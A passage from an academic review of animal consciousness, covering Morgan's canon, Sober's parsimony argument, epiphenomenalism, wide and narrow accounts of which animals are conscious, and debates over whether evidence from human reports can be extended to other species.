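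A researcher who follows Morgan's canon will less often credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but will more often deny it one it has. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, points out that avoiding the first mistake cannot justify the canon, since a rule that favored crediting animals with faculties would protect against the second mistake equally well.

Morgan also had an evolutionary argument for the canon. Sober dismissed this argument in 2000 but now defends it. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace it to two of Morgan's assumptions: that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both are true, behaviour that the lower faculty can produce is not evidence that the higher one has evolved.

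The argument works for faculties that build on one another, but conscious and unconscious ways of producing the same behaviour may instead be alternatives, so an animal could have either without the other. Sober's own argument deals with such alternatives.

### Counting origins

Sober thinks that whether I can infer anything about other minds from my own depends on whether the two are connected, not on the size of the sample. Philosophers used to object that this inference relies on a sample of one. Sober compares my mind and another's to two urns of coloured balls. If the contents of the urns are unrelated, we learn nothing about the second by drawing a thousand balls from the first. If they are related, even one ball may be informative. Similarly, I can reasonably infer from my own navel that other people have navels, but not from my purple bow tie that they own one. Common ancestry can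 provide the connection needed to infer something about another mind from my own.

Biologists already use ancestry this way when they reconstruct family trees. Sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles do not. If their ancestors were wingless, a tree that groups sparrows with robins requires wings to have evolved only once, while a tree that groups robins with crocodiles requires at least two changes. Biologists prefer the tree with fewer changes, a principle called cladistic parsimony. The primatologist Frans de Waal applied it to animal minds, and Sober worked out when it applies.

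In experiments by Ben-Haim's team, both humans and macaques learned to look away from a star that was shown for long enough to see. Suppose that a conscious process produces this behaviour in humans, that an unconscious process could also produce it, and that the remote ancestors of both species did not behave this way. If macaques use the same process as humans, it need only have evolved once, before the two lineages separated. If macaques use the unconscious process, then one process evolved in the human lineage and a different one in the macaque lineage. Parsimony therefore favours the hypothesis that macaques use the conscious process.

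The result changes with the starting assumptions. The table gives the smallest number of changes that each hypothesis needs.

| Situation | Animal uses the same conscious process as humans | Animal uses a different, unconscious process | Simpler hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common ancestor lacked the behaviour, and both species inherited it from a later shared ancestor | 1 | 2 | Same process |
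| The common ancestor already produced the behaviour unconsciously | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| The behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| The two species are known to use different neural machinery for the behaviour | 2 | 2 | Neither |

A sceptic about macaque consciousness is likely to choose the second row, because one change is enough to explain everything if the ancestors of monkeys and humans looked away from things without any experience and experience arrived later in the human line. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence from more distant relatives that the earlier ancestors could not look away from things at all.

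The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a worm-like animal that presumably lacked any behaviour as sophisticated as theirs and ours. The behaviour therefore evolved twice, and so did whatever produces it, whether or not octopuses are conscious. Parsimony gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis that they are conscious over the hypothesis that they are not. Sober thinks this is the right result. Some ants capture the young of other colonies as "slaves", but their resemblance to human slaveholders is no reason to infer that they have the same motives.

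Crows fall at least partly under the fourth row, because their counterpart of our prefrontal cortex has no layers. But no two species have identical brains, so a difference counts only if it matters for consciousness, and researchers disagree about whether layers do.

Sober thinks that fewer changes matter here because they make the evidence more probable, not because simplicity is valuable in itself. He derives this from three assumptions: a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor did not, no evolutionary change is certain or impossible, and two lineages evolve independently once they have separated. It follows that I am more likely to have a conscious process if my relative has it than if my relative has the unconscious alternative.

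By the same reasoning, close relatives are better evidence than distant ones. Each branch of the family tree can be given a number below 1 for how strongly its two ends are correlated. The correlation between two species is then the product of the numbers along the path that joins them. If the branches from humans and macaques back to their common ancestor each have the value 0.9, the correlation between the two species is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The path from humans to mice runs through an older common ancestor. If the extra stretch back to that ancestor also has the value 0.9, and the rate of change is the same on the mouse's side, the correlation falls to 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for consciousness.

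The argument is seriously limited because it shows only that the human case raises the probability that a macaque is conscious, not by how much or whether the probability ends up above one half. It also requires consciousness to run in families as other traits do. Sober concedes that judging this may require reasonable opinions about which other individuals have the trait. Someone who begins with no opinion about any mind except their own would find that judgment hard to make.

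### Whether feelings do anything

The parsimony argument also assumes that, in humans, the conscious process helps produce the behaviour. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley denied this in 1874. He reported experiments on frogs that kept making much the same reflex movements after he had cut the spinal cord or removed large parts of the brain. He assumed that a frog without a brain could not be conscious, and since it could still do what it had done before, he concluded that its consciousness had been superfluous. He thought the same was true of people, and saw "no proof that any state of consciousness" causes a bodily movement. This view is called epiphenomenalism.

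The frogs do not support such a general conclusion. At most, they show that some movements do not need consciousness, which most people accept about reflexes. A frog without a brain cannot do everything an intact frog can.

In 1890 the psychologist William James argued against epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effect on what we do. He observed that our feelings fit our needs, since burning is dangerous and hurts, while breathing is necessary and does not cause agony. Natural selection can only favour traits that affect survival or reproduction, so it could not have produced this fit if feelings had no effects. Burning might as easily have given "thrills of delight", and people would still have pulled their hands away. The fit is too good to be luck, so James concluded that feelings do affect what we do.

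A modern epiphenomenalist can offer another explanation, in which conscious feeling evolved without being useful in itself. Animals need to mark things as good or bad for them, which researchers call valence, but this marking need not be felt. Mikhalevich (2025) argues in *Consciousness at sea* that natural selection may have favoured valence, with feeling as a by-product. In her analogy, if a quirk of development made every bird's feathers blue, blue would be present wherever there were wings but would contribute nothing to flight. Feeling could likewise accompany every evaluation an animal makes without helping it to choose.

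This would explain why feelings fit our needs, but only if unpleasant feelings reliably accompany the marking of harm. Epiphenomenalists still have to explain why they do, when pleasant feelings or none at all would have served equally well. Mikhalevich accepts that by-product explanations are demanding, since they must explain both why the main trait evolved and how the by-product came with it. Nobody has yet explained how the unpleasant feeling of pain came with the marking of harm.

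James's argument therefore makes it more likely than not that pleasure and pain influence human behaviour. The argument is less useful for deciding which animals have these feelings. We know that human feelings fit human needs because people can say what they feel. When a snail withdraws from something harmful, we see only that its behaviour fits its needs. The behaviour would fit just as well if the evaluation behind it were unfelt, and even bacteria approach some things and withdraw from others.

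### Wide and narrow accounts

Several researchers have tried to say when consciousness began and which living animals inherited it. Proposed dates range from the first living cells, 3.8 billion years ago, to the first humans. Most accounts fall between these, and they differ mainly over whether to include fish and some invertebrates or only mammals, birds and perhaps reptiles.

Wide accounts tend to settle on the same three groups, which are vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods (the group that includes insects, crustaceans and spiders). The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka arrive at them by way of learning. They propose that the sign of consciousness is "unlimited associative learning", a package of four abilities:

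- learning about a new combination of stimuli, such as a particular sound, sight and smell together;
- building long chains of associations, so that something already learned can be the basis for learning something else;
- trace conditioning, or learning across a gap in time;
- changing the value of something already learned, for instance when a source of food becomes a source of harm.

The learning is "unlimited" because an animal with this package is capable of more associations than it could form in its lifetime. Ginsburg and Jablonka chose the package by starting from capacities that researchers with different theories might agree are sufficient for consciousness when they occur together, such as evaluating things and combining the senses into a unified whole. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all of them. They don't rule out that such learning could happen unconsciously,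 but they consider it a compelling sign of consciousness in an animal that evolved on Earth. On their account, such learning appeared during the Cambrian, the period of rapid animal diversification that began about 540 million years ago, and evolved several times.

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use two criteria for consciousness. They infer that an animal experiences a unified image of its surroundings if its nerves carry point-by-point maps from several senses and these maps converge in the brain. They infer that it has good and bad feelings if it can learn new actions to get what helps it and avoid what harms it. They find that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods meet both criteria.

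Both accounts infer experience from ability, a step that critics do not accept. Mikhalevich notes that Ginsburg and Jablonka draw on global workspace theory. Broadcasting information through the brain gives an animal access consciousness of it, but this does not show that the information is felt. The evidence that people need awareness for trace conditioning is mixed.

Accounts that attribute consciousness to a wide range of animals also disagree about borderline cases. Some sea slugs and snails have a brain circuit that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and helps the animal learn from them. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect it has too few neurons to produce a feeling. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks evaluation becomes felt when an animal can learn, in an open-ended way, which of its actions have good results. On Mikhalevich's reading, the circuit seems to satisfy Godfrey-Smith's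 criterion.

If a wide account is correct, consciousness may have evolved separately in each of the three groups, or once in their worm-like common ancestor. A single origin is simpler in that consciousness evolves only once, but it may also require losses, because the same ancestor gave rise to earthworms, clams and starfish. Unless these animals are conscious too, their ancestors must have lost consciousness, and each loss is another evolutionary change.

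The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey defends one of the best-known narrow accounts, which links consciousness to warm blood and so limits it to mammals and birds. His view draws heavily on his work with Helen, a macaque whose visual cortex had been surgically removed. He showed that she could still use sight to guide her movements very well, apparently without the normal experience of seeing. Humphrey distinguishes experience from "cognitive consciousness", the ability to take in and use information at a fairly high level. He thinks experience arose when animals began to respond internally to what was happening to them instead of reacting outwardly, and that its purpose is to make what happens matter to the individual.

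The link between consciousness and warm blood is speculative, and it implies a more complicated evolutionary history. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to mammals, so if birds and mammals are conscious and crocodiles are not, consciousness either evolved twice or evolved once and disappeared in several groups of reptiles. Cabanac's version includes reptiles, so it needs only one origin. But warm-bloodedness itself seems to have evolved separately in birds and mammals, so two origins are not much of a problem for Humphrey's view. LeDoux's view is narrower still in practice, since it stops at mammals.

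Both sides can accept the same fossil dates for the appearance of brains, limbs and warm blood. They disagree about what an animal can do without conscious experience. Humphrey can grant that bees and octopuses learn everything on Ginsburg and Jablonka's list, because he thinks that Helen used her eyes skilfully without consciously seeing anything. If blindsight is in fact dim but conscious vision, his account loses much of its support. If experiments on people show that all four kinds of learning depend on conscious perception, the wide accounts become considerably stronger. If people can manage all four with stimuli they never consciously perceive, the combination is a poor marker of consciousness in any animal. Fish are a good test case, since they are cold-blooded and have no cortex but can learn a great deal.

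### Starting from evolution

Some researchers hope that evolution can do more than connect the findings from living animals. In *Animal Consciousness and Phenomenological Complexity*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2023) proposes making evolutionary theory the starting point for explaining consciousness. He argues that animals' lives became much more complicated in the Cambrian. More flexible bodies gave them many more actions to choose between, and a bad choice could lead to their death or the loss of their offspring. Veit argues that consciousness evolved to solve this problem, because pleasure and pain could serve as the common currency that Cabanac described.

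de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, criticise this method, which they call "evolution-first". They grant Veit that Cambrian animals needed a common currency. What follows, they argue, is that the animals needed valence, and valence may be unfelt. Veit admits that an unconscious system could have done the job but thinks that a conscious one would have done it more efficiently. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this, and that to get any he would have to study living animals. An example would be a brain mechanism for handling trade-offs that responded differently to stimuli people reported seeing and stimuli they did not.

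They also think that evolutionary stories are too easy to invent. Humphrey has suggested that consciousness evolved so that animals could understand their own minds and so predict what others would do. This sounds as plausible as Veit's story, but it treats self-awareness as the basic form of consciousness, while Veit's treats pleasure and pain as basic. The Cambrian record does not help us choose between them. A fossil braincase can show that a brain region grew, but that is evidence about consciousness only if we already know how the region is related to consciousness.

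The criticism does not apply to Ginsburg and Jablonka or Godfrey-Smith, who start from the abilities of living animals and then work out the evolutionary history. De Weerd and Dung think evolution has many uses in this secondary role. Credible evidence that a species' earlier- and later-branching relatives are conscious is good evidence that the species is too. If arthropods turn out to be conscious, researchers should look next at velvet worms, which are among their closest relatives. If two species are conscious but their common ancestor was not, any function consciousness has in both may be one it always has.

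### What consciousness might be for

In November 2025 the Royal Society published a theme issue on the possible evolutionary functions of consciousness, with contributions from 28 researchers. In the introduction, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) argue that if consciousness has a function, researchers can test which species carry it out, including animals whose brains are very different from ours, such as insects and octopuses.

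The editors group many of the proposals by whether they concern the future, the present or the past. Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal concerns the future, because learning prepares an animal for what comes next. Brown and Birch, like Cabanac before them, focus on the choices an animal must make in the present, when it is hungry, thirsty and in danger all at once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account concerns the past, because he thought consciousness assembles recent events into a coherent present. Fitch's own proposal combines two of these time frames. He suggests that consciousness broadcasts an animal's decisions and their results to every brain circuit that contributed, so that each circuit can be adjusted according to how much it helped or hurt the result and work better next time.

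Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller suggest that feelings were useful for living in groups once Cambrian animals had become harder to predict. In their account, separation from the group felt bad and rejoining it felt good, which kept animals together. Part of their evidence is that many species will put up with bodily pain to relieve social pain.

Many of these ideas could be true together. Fitch and colleagues compare consciousness with feathers, which appeared in dinosaurs before powered flight and now help birds fly, stay warm, shed water and attract mates. But the contributors were free to define consciousness as they liked, so some of their disagreements about its function may arise because they mean different kinds of consciousness.

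In the same issue, Mikhalevich describes a circularity that any such programme has to overcome. If researchers knew what consciousness was for, they could look for it in lineages that had faced the problems it helps solve. But to find out what it is for, they need to compare conscious animals with unconscious ones, which requires reliable markers of consciousness. De Weerd and Dung would start with people, because people can report their experiences.

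## Applying the same standards to humans

Nearly all the evidence about animal consciousness depends at some point on people's reports of their own experience. Experimenters learn from these reports that a masked number went unseen, that a blindsight patient did not consciously see a light, and that activity in certain brain regions accompanies experience. Animals give no reports of this kind, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. One way to find out is to apply the same standard of evidence to humans and animals. People who have used this same-standards argument have reached opposite conclusions.

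### Accept both or deny both

When someone hits a finger with a hammer and shouts, we infer that it hurts. In *On the difficulty of distinguishing between conscious brain functions in humans* (2000), the psychologist Bernard Baars argued that we always judge other people's experiences by inference from their behaviour and brains, and that this evidence is "essentially identical" in other mammals. To be consistent, we must either deny that other people are conscious, which hardly anyone does, or accept that other mammals are conscious too. He thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who disagreed.

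Much of Baars's evidence concerns being awake. He found no reported exception among mammals to the pattern of fast, irregular brain activity in waking and slow, regular activity in deep sleep. Damage to less than a cubic centimetre of the brainstem can abolish the waking state, whereas surgeons can remove an entire hemisphere without causing a coma. He concluded that the size of the cortex, which varies greatly among mammals, is irrelevant to whether they are awake and perceiving. Humans are far better at learning words, and pigeons at finding their way, but he regarded these as differences in intelligence rather than consciousness.

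Baars also drew on recordings from macaques during binocular rivalry, when only one of two pictures is visible at a time. In early visual areas, some neurons responded to the visible picture and others to the hidden one. In an area of the lower temporal lobe that represents whole objects, 90 per cent of neurons responded only to the visible one. Scientists routinely apply such findings to human vision, and Baars argued that they must also be able to infer from human experience to the macaque's.

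Baars's argument depends most on how he treats reports. Researchers accept a person's button press in an experiment as a report, so he accepts an animal's too. He suggests that even telling stimuli apart may count as a report. In his view, an animal that can match a tone to the same note an octave higher, and distinguish it from a note a semitone away, is doing something equivalent to describing what it hears.

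But a person's button press has meaning because the experimenter explained when to press, the person understood, and either of them can ask later what a press meant. An animal learns which response brings food or juice, as Yoshida and Isa pointed out about their monkeys. Matching tones is even less like a report, since blindsight patients can tell an X from an O while saying they see neither. So the evidence from waking brains is very similar across mammals, but humans and other mammals differ in the evidence from reports. Baars's conclusion follows only if reports add little to the other evidence.

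### Humans without their reports

Other people suspect that reports add nearly everything. Their version of the argument imagines scientists who must decide whether humans are conscious using only the methods available for animals:

1. Leave out everything that people say or signal about their own experiences, and judge them by their behaviour, brains and ancestry.
2. That evidence would not prove that people are conscious. They guard wounds and weigh harm against reward, but something that felt nothing might do the same. They have a cortex and a thalamus, but without reports nobody could connect these with experience. Their ancestry would help only if the scientists already knew that some related creature was conscious.
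3. We are sure all the same that people are conscious. Our certainty must come from what we left out, which is people's reports, and from each person's knowledge of their own experience.
4. With animals, we have only behaviour, brains and ancestry. This evidence seems persuasive because human reports have connected similar behaviour and similar brains with experience, so it borrows its force from report.

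The imagined scientists would be worse off than researchers who study animals today. Nobody could have told them that masking hides a number, or that DB saw nothing in the place where he pointed so accurately. They could not tell from the film of TN walking down the corridor that he was blind. Nor could they list markers of consciousness by comparing how people respond to stimuli they report seeing and to stimuli they do not.

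Some researchers conclude that science cannot establish whether any animal is conscious, a position called agnosticism. A separate claim is that an animal's failure to supply proof is not evidence that it lacks consciousness, since conscious people would fail in the same way. Agnostics can accept this claim, and so can people who find the evidence for animal consciousness fairly good.

### The agnostics

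Gutfreund considers consciousness in other animals a matter of belief. He calls the difficulty "a fundamental, unsolvable problem" and does not expect better experiments to help, because neuroscientists can observe only cognitive behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it. By cognitive behaviour he means hidden activities of the brain, such as attention, planning and decision-making. He blames the popularity of the opposite view on anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit whatever resembles us with feelings like ours, but considers this tendency a sensible guide to animal welfare.

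LeDoux begins with how researchers distinguish conscious from unconscious processing in people. People can respond verbally or non-verbally to something they are conscious of, but only non-verbally to something they are not. Animals respond only non-verbally, so the form of a response doesn't show whether it reflects experience. LeDoux thinks consciousness is hard to verify without language, but he does not conclude that it requires language. He also thinks claims about animals rest "more on intuitions and beliefs than on data". His division between verbal and non-verbal responses needs a small correction, because a blindsight patient can guess aloud that a line is vertical without consciously seeing it. It matters more whether the words describe the line or the patient's experience of it.

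The zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins raises a related worry in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017). She notes that people often have several routes to the same action, only some of which involve conscious experience. Seeing an animal perform the action does not tell us which route it took, and differences in brain circuitry make the comparison with humans even harder. But she does not think that animals lack consciousness. Her book *Who is Conscious?* (2026) grew out of annoyance at people's growing certainty about what animals feel, and she insists that questioning the evidence is not the same as disagreeing with the conclusion.

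The philosopher Aida Roige suspects that the trouble goes beyond particular experiments. *Strategies To Attribute Phenomenal Consciousness To Animals, And Why They Fail* (Roige, 2018) reviews the best attempts and proposes guidelines for improving on them. Some of these guidelines conflict, which Roige attributes to an underlying "Kinda Hard problem".

### The charge of circularity

Gutfreund also objects that the reasoning behind animal tests is circular. Ben-Haim's team knew that their test separated seen stars from unseen ones because they had asked people. When the monkeys responded as the people had, he says, researchers were back at their original question of whether an animal that responds like a human also has feelings like a human's.

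The experimenters need to assume that a certain pattern of responses goes with awareness in people, that monkeys show this pattern, and that it goes with awareness in monkeys too. Their experiments support the first two claims. The argument would be circular if their only reason for the third were that monkeys respond like people. But macaques and humans also have similar visual systems and share ancestry. These reasons are not conclusive, but they do not assume that monkeys are conscious. Such reasons are much weaker for bees, so the charge of circularity is correspondingly stronger.

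Gutfreund's reason for calling the problem unsolvable would also apply to people. If neuroscientists can conclude nothing about experience because they observe only cognitive behaviour and its mechanisms, they can conclude nothing about other people's experience either, since reports are produced by the same kind of processes. He has to either accept that human consciousness is also a matter of belief or explain why reports are evidence of experience when no other behaviour is. Baars's demand for consistency is persuasive here, although his claim that the evidence is identical goes too far.

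### Unconscious and nonconscious

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, argue that even if people could exercise an ability only on stimuli they consciously perceived, that would not make it a valid sign of consciousness in other creatures. They call this the indicator validity problem. Doctors can check a new test for a disease on patients who have it and patients who do not. To check a test for consciousness the same way, researchers would need some creatures they already knew were conscious and others they already knew were not.

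Researchers use the difference between conscious and unconscious processing within people as a substitute for the difference between conscious and nonconscious creatures. Browning and Veit call processing "unconscious" if it happens outside awareness in an otherwise conscious creature, and "nonconscious" if it happens in a creature that has no experiences at all. People process a masked number unconsciously, but if sea anemones feel nothing, everything they do is nonconscious. The distribution question is about which creatures are conscious, while the human experiments compare two kinds of processing within conscious creatures.

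Their analogy is an attempt to find the signs of life by comparing living organisms with dead ones. Dead organisms decompose, but anyone who took decomposition as the mark of lifelessness would have to conclude that rocks are alive, because rocks don't decompose.

The substitute could mislead researchers in two ways. A task that people can do only consciously might be one that other creatures do without consciousness. Human ancestors may have done it that way too, until conscious control took over and the older mechanism disappeared. Researchers might also dismiss an ability because people can exercise it unconsciously, when it may exist only in creatures that are conscious at other times and so be a good sign of consciousness. Drivers sometimes arrive home with no memory of the journey, and people on certain sleeping drugs have driven, shopped and cooked while asleep, but they learned to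 drive and cook while awake.

That second possibility weakens the sceptics' use of blindsight. TN had decades of ordinary sight before his strokes, so his walk down the corridor does not show that a creature that had never seen anything consciously could do the same.

Browning and Veit add that agreement among several indicators adds little assurance if researchers validated them all on the same human contrast. This affects Crump and Birch's proposal to look for one threshold across many tasks, since researchers would choose those tasks by comparing conscious and unconscious perception in people. Andrew Crump offers a partial answer in *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022), a collection of views from fifteen researchers. He suggests looking for the contrast inside the animal. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines look different because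 they lie between converging lines, and the effect disappears in people when the converging lines are hidden from awareness. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it, and this effect persists in people even when the surrounding circles are hidden. If hiding the surrounding shapes removed one illusion in a bird but not the other, the bird's processing would be divided as ours is.

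Crump's test would not solve the problem, because a creature without experiences could still have two kinds of processing. But if an animal passed, the sceptic would have to explain why a nonconscious animal has a division that matches the one between conscious and unconscious processing in people.

### A report is behaviour too

The argument about humans without reports gives report a special status, but another person's report is also behaviour. The experimenter hears a sound or records a key press and has to interpret it. Reports can also be wrong. Browning and Veit describe people who say they are conscious of what is in front of them but cannot identify details, or notice changes, outside the focus of their attention. Others may invent an experience, or have one and forget it before anyone asks. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because there is no independent record of the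 experience.

We trust reports of experience because each of us knows from our own case that a conscious experience usually accompanies the words "I saw it", and we assume the same is true of others. This is an inference from resemblance, the same general kind we make when we infer that a dog is in pain. But other people resemble us far more than dogs do, since they can answer unexpected questions and tell us whether they are describing a light or their experience of it. A person's report is therefore much better evidence than an animal's guarding of a wound.

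Researchers could apply the same standard to people, crows and bees by ignoring reports altogether. Some count any perception as conscious if the subject uses it to respond more accurately than chance. The philosopher David Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, objects that this standard counts people as consciously perceiving things they firmly deny perceiving. By this standard, DB consciously saw the light that he said he did not see. Researchers who think blindsight is faint conscious vision would accept this result, but they cannot assume that accurate behaviour always involves experience, because that is the point in dispute.

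### One species, one kind of brain

LeDoux gives a reason to think other people are conscious that does not depend on their reports. All humans, apart from those with brain disorders, have brains with the same basic parts and capacities, so anyone who is conscious of their own mental states can assume with some confidence that other people can be conscious of theirs.

The similarity between human brains is a good answer to the claim that humans without their reports would be in the same position as animals. A woman who knew that she had experiences, but had never heard anyone else describe theirs, would still have much better reason to think that her neighbour is conscious than that a crab is. She would not need to know which part of her brain matters for consciousness, because her neighbour's brain has all the same parts.

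A person can infer that other people are conscious without relying on their reports, but to work out how far that inference extends to other species, she would need to know which features of the brain go with experience. A macaque has a smaller prefrontal cortex than a human, a crow's counterpart of it has no layers, and a crab has no cortex at all. Researchers know little about which of these differences matter, and they have learned it largely from people's reports. This gap in knowledge matters little for mammals, whose brains share so many parts with ours, but a great deal for bees.

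The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, another contributor to the collection by Birch and colleagues, thinks that monkeys are similar enough to humans. Damage to the primary visual cortex interrupts the same pathway in both species and has the same effect on behaviour. Lamme argues that anyone who thinks only the humans have lost an experience must suppose that humans have some extra ingredient beyond the brain. But a sceptic can point instead to differences between the two species' brains, since some theories make consciousness depend on the parts that differ. Lamme's argument will convince only someone who already thinks that those parts do not matter.

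### The best explanation

Another reply is that we accept other people's consciousness because it best explains what they do, and that the same reasoning applies to many animals. The philosopher Michael Tye relies on Isaac Newton's rule that we should assign the same causes to the same effects unless we have a reason not to. If pain makes people guard their wounds, we should also prefer that explanation when an animal guards one. Kristin Andrews goes further, proposing that researchers assume from the start that animals are conscious, then study the different forms their consciousness takes. Rosenthal objects that this settles the question by assuming the answer.

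In a 2024 dialogue with his own inner critic, Birch sets out why a scientist might resist such reasoning. We can reasonably infer from oddly shaped footprints in the snow that someone with shoes of that shape walked past, but a physicist cannot announce a new particle to explain one strange track in a detector. The critic appeals to the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel's rule that a scientific explanation may cite a cause only if there is independent evidence that the cause exists and can produce the effect. Charles Darwin followed this rule by analysing selective breeding at length, to show that selection exists and can produce large changes, before he used natural selection to explain the diversity of life.

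According to the critic, conscious states do not meet this standard. Some philosophers, called illusionists, doubt that conscious states exist in the sense most people suppose, and epiphenomenalists doubt that they affect behaviour. Others think that experiences cause little besides reports of experience, in which case an animal's behaviour would provide almost no evidence about them.

Birch answers from his own experience. He went to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris one April because he had enjoyed a visit the year before, and he says the enjoyment itself influenced him, not an unconscious process that accompanied it. The critic replies that psychology had good reason to exclude this kind of evidence, because relying on introspection had held the field back. A scientist should treat people's statements about their experiences as something to explain, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed,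 and look for the brain processes that produce them. The scientist could then ask whether animals have similar processes without asking whether they have experiences.

Dennett's proposal treats humans and animals alike, but it leaves science with no conscious states to discuss in either. A sceptic cannot consistently exclude first-person evidence from the study of animals and also say that science has established consciousness in people, because that conclusion rests on first-person evidence. Birch says he once agreed with excluding such evidence but now thinks introspection can provide tentative evidence if researchers treat it cautiously. But human introspection does not settle whether animals are conscious. Birch's memory of the museum is evidence that enjoyment guides some human choices, while a rat's choices might depend on a reward signal that the rat does not feel.

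In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik argue that neither analogy nor inference to the best explanation is enough alone to infer consciousness in other species, and propose combining them. Under their method, consciousness must help explain the trait in humans, or be part of what the trait explains, and the traits in the other species must relate to one another as they do in us. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, they compare this with the discovery of sound waves, which scientists reached by analogy with waves in water. The combined method is stricter than relying on similar behavior because it excludes resemblances that have nothing to do with consciousness, but Negro and Mudrik acknowledge that nobody knows how close the match has to be.

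### Touch and the thermometer

Even if evidence for animal consciousness now depends on human reports, it need not always do so. Birch compares verbal report to judging a liquid's temperature by putting a hand in it, which gave people a way to start measuring heat but not one they had to keep. Bayne, Seth and colleagues make the same comparison in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. People first judged temperature by feel, then built thermometers whose readings mostly agreed with those judgements, for example that boiling water is hotter than ice. They came to trust the thermometer when the two disagreed, and they can also use thermometers in a furnace, which nobody could test by hand.

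Thermometers were first judged by touch and became more reliable than it, so evidence can be better than its source. But people could compare touch with a thermometer in any bath or room, and could check thermometers against one another. Researchers can compare reports with another measure of consciousness only in people who can report, which excludes non-human animals.

No-report experiments, such as Hesse and Tsao's with eye movements, are an early attempt at such an instrument. The experimenter uses reports once, to check that some involuntary response changes with what people experience, and afterwards measures only the response. This separates the brain activity that goes with seeing from the activity that goes with reporting. But nobody can make the initial check on a monkey, so the link between its eye movements and any experience is still inferred from people.

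Bayne and colleagues want to extend the method gradually. They assume that consciousness is a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature, as all samples of gold do. Researchers would begin with healthy adults, who can report, and run several tests of consciousness on them. They would place some trust in tests that agreed with the reports and with one another. They would then try these tests on a neighbouring group, such as infants, brain-damaged patients who cannot respond, or close animal relatives, and add any new tests that suited that group. If a test no longer agreed with the others, they would trust it less, even for healthy adults. They would repeat this with each new group, and could also conclude that some reports were wrong.

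How close a group is to adult humans depends on what researchers compare. Newborn babies are closer than octopuses by ancestry, but adult octopuses may be closer by some cognitive measures. Bayne and colleagues hope that later findings will settle such questions. The philosopher François Kammerer, another contributor to Birch's collection, thinks there is a decent chance that the starting assumption is wrong and "consciousness" does not pick out a real division in nature.

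Rosenthal objects that a cluster of tests is no help unless each one is reliable. This is too strong, because several unreliable tests can be convincing together if they have no common reason to be wrong. Browning and Veit's objection is more serious, since tests that researchers validated on the same human contrast do have such a reason. Agreement among tests also shows only that they measure the same thing, which might be wakefulness or working memory. In people, researchers can use reports to tell these apart from consciousness. With each step away from people, they have to rely more on the tests themselves. Replacing one long inference with several shorter ones is an improvement, but the doubts about each one add up.

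### Starting from the human case

Rosenthal thinks that the comparison with other people misrepresents the question about animals. Doubting whether other people are conscious raises a sceptical problem in philosophy, but whether a monkey consciously sees is a factual question. Experiments have shown that people have both conscious and unconscious mental states, and scientists want to know which kind the monkey has. Rosenthal argues that behavioural markers cannot answer this, because a mental state affects behaviour through its content, which can be the same whether or not the state is conscious.

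Following Dennett, he would begin with humans, because the human case gives the word "conscious" its meaning. In his view, scientists should work out the best theory of consciousness in people and then apply it to animals. There are 22 current theories, but he thinks only a few are serious contenders. He also points out that nobody had an acceptable theory of motion before modern physics, and that this was no reason to do without one. His own theory is that a mental state is conscious when the individual in that state has a thought about being in it. Unlike Dennett, he expects that some animals have conscious states, and he proposes an indirect experiment that uses people's ability to register a change without being aware of it.

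Rosenthal's main example is Humphrey's macaque Helen. Without her primary visual cortex, she could still avoid obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in the air. Rosenthal says it is beyond serious question that she had lost all conscious vision, because people with this damage report losing theirs. Elaborate behaviour therefore cannot show that an animal sees consciously. He adds that nobody can assume she saw consciously before the operation either.

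These two claims are hard to reconcile. To say that Helen lost conscious vision, Rosenthal has to apply what people report after brain damage to a macaque, because human and macaque visual systems are alike. If that is legitimate, people's reports about intact vision should also tell us something about Helen's vision before her operation. If the species are too different, he does not know that her later vision was unconscious. He has separate reasons for thinking that she saw consciously at first, so he could easily give up his caution about her earlier vision. But then he would be accepting an inference from a similar brain, which he elsewhere treats as highly unlikely to help without a theory.

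### The steps that survive

If "proof" means ruling out every unconscious explanation, then without people's reports, their behaviour, brains and ancestry would not prove that they are conscious. We would still have stronger evidence for consciousness in other people than in animals, because anyone who knows that they are conscious has a strong reason to think the same of another human with the same kind of brain. Our certainty about other people therefore starts with our own consciousness, and their reports make the inference much stronger and more detailed.

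The claim about borrowed force is right about where the evidence came from, since researchers can interpret most markers only because people have reported what they did and did not experience. The markers can still be useful in animals, but their value depends on how likely it is that the connection between marker and experience found in people also holds in the animal. The connection is more likely to hold in a macaque than in a crow, and in a crow than in a bee.

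The remaining argument supports uncertainty that grows with an animal's distance from humans, and doubt about anyone who claims to have settled the question with a single experiment. It would justify agnosticism about all animals if science accepted only proof, but science would then have to be agnostic about other people too.

The other conclusion, that an animal's failure to supply proof is not evidence against its being conscious, holds almost entirely. An observation is evidence against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An animal that cannot speak will fail to provide proof that depends on speech whether or not it is conscious, so its failure is not evidence either way. The same reasoning does not automatically apply to an animal that fails a test that a conscious animal of its kind would probably pass.

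## Humans who are conscious but cannot say so

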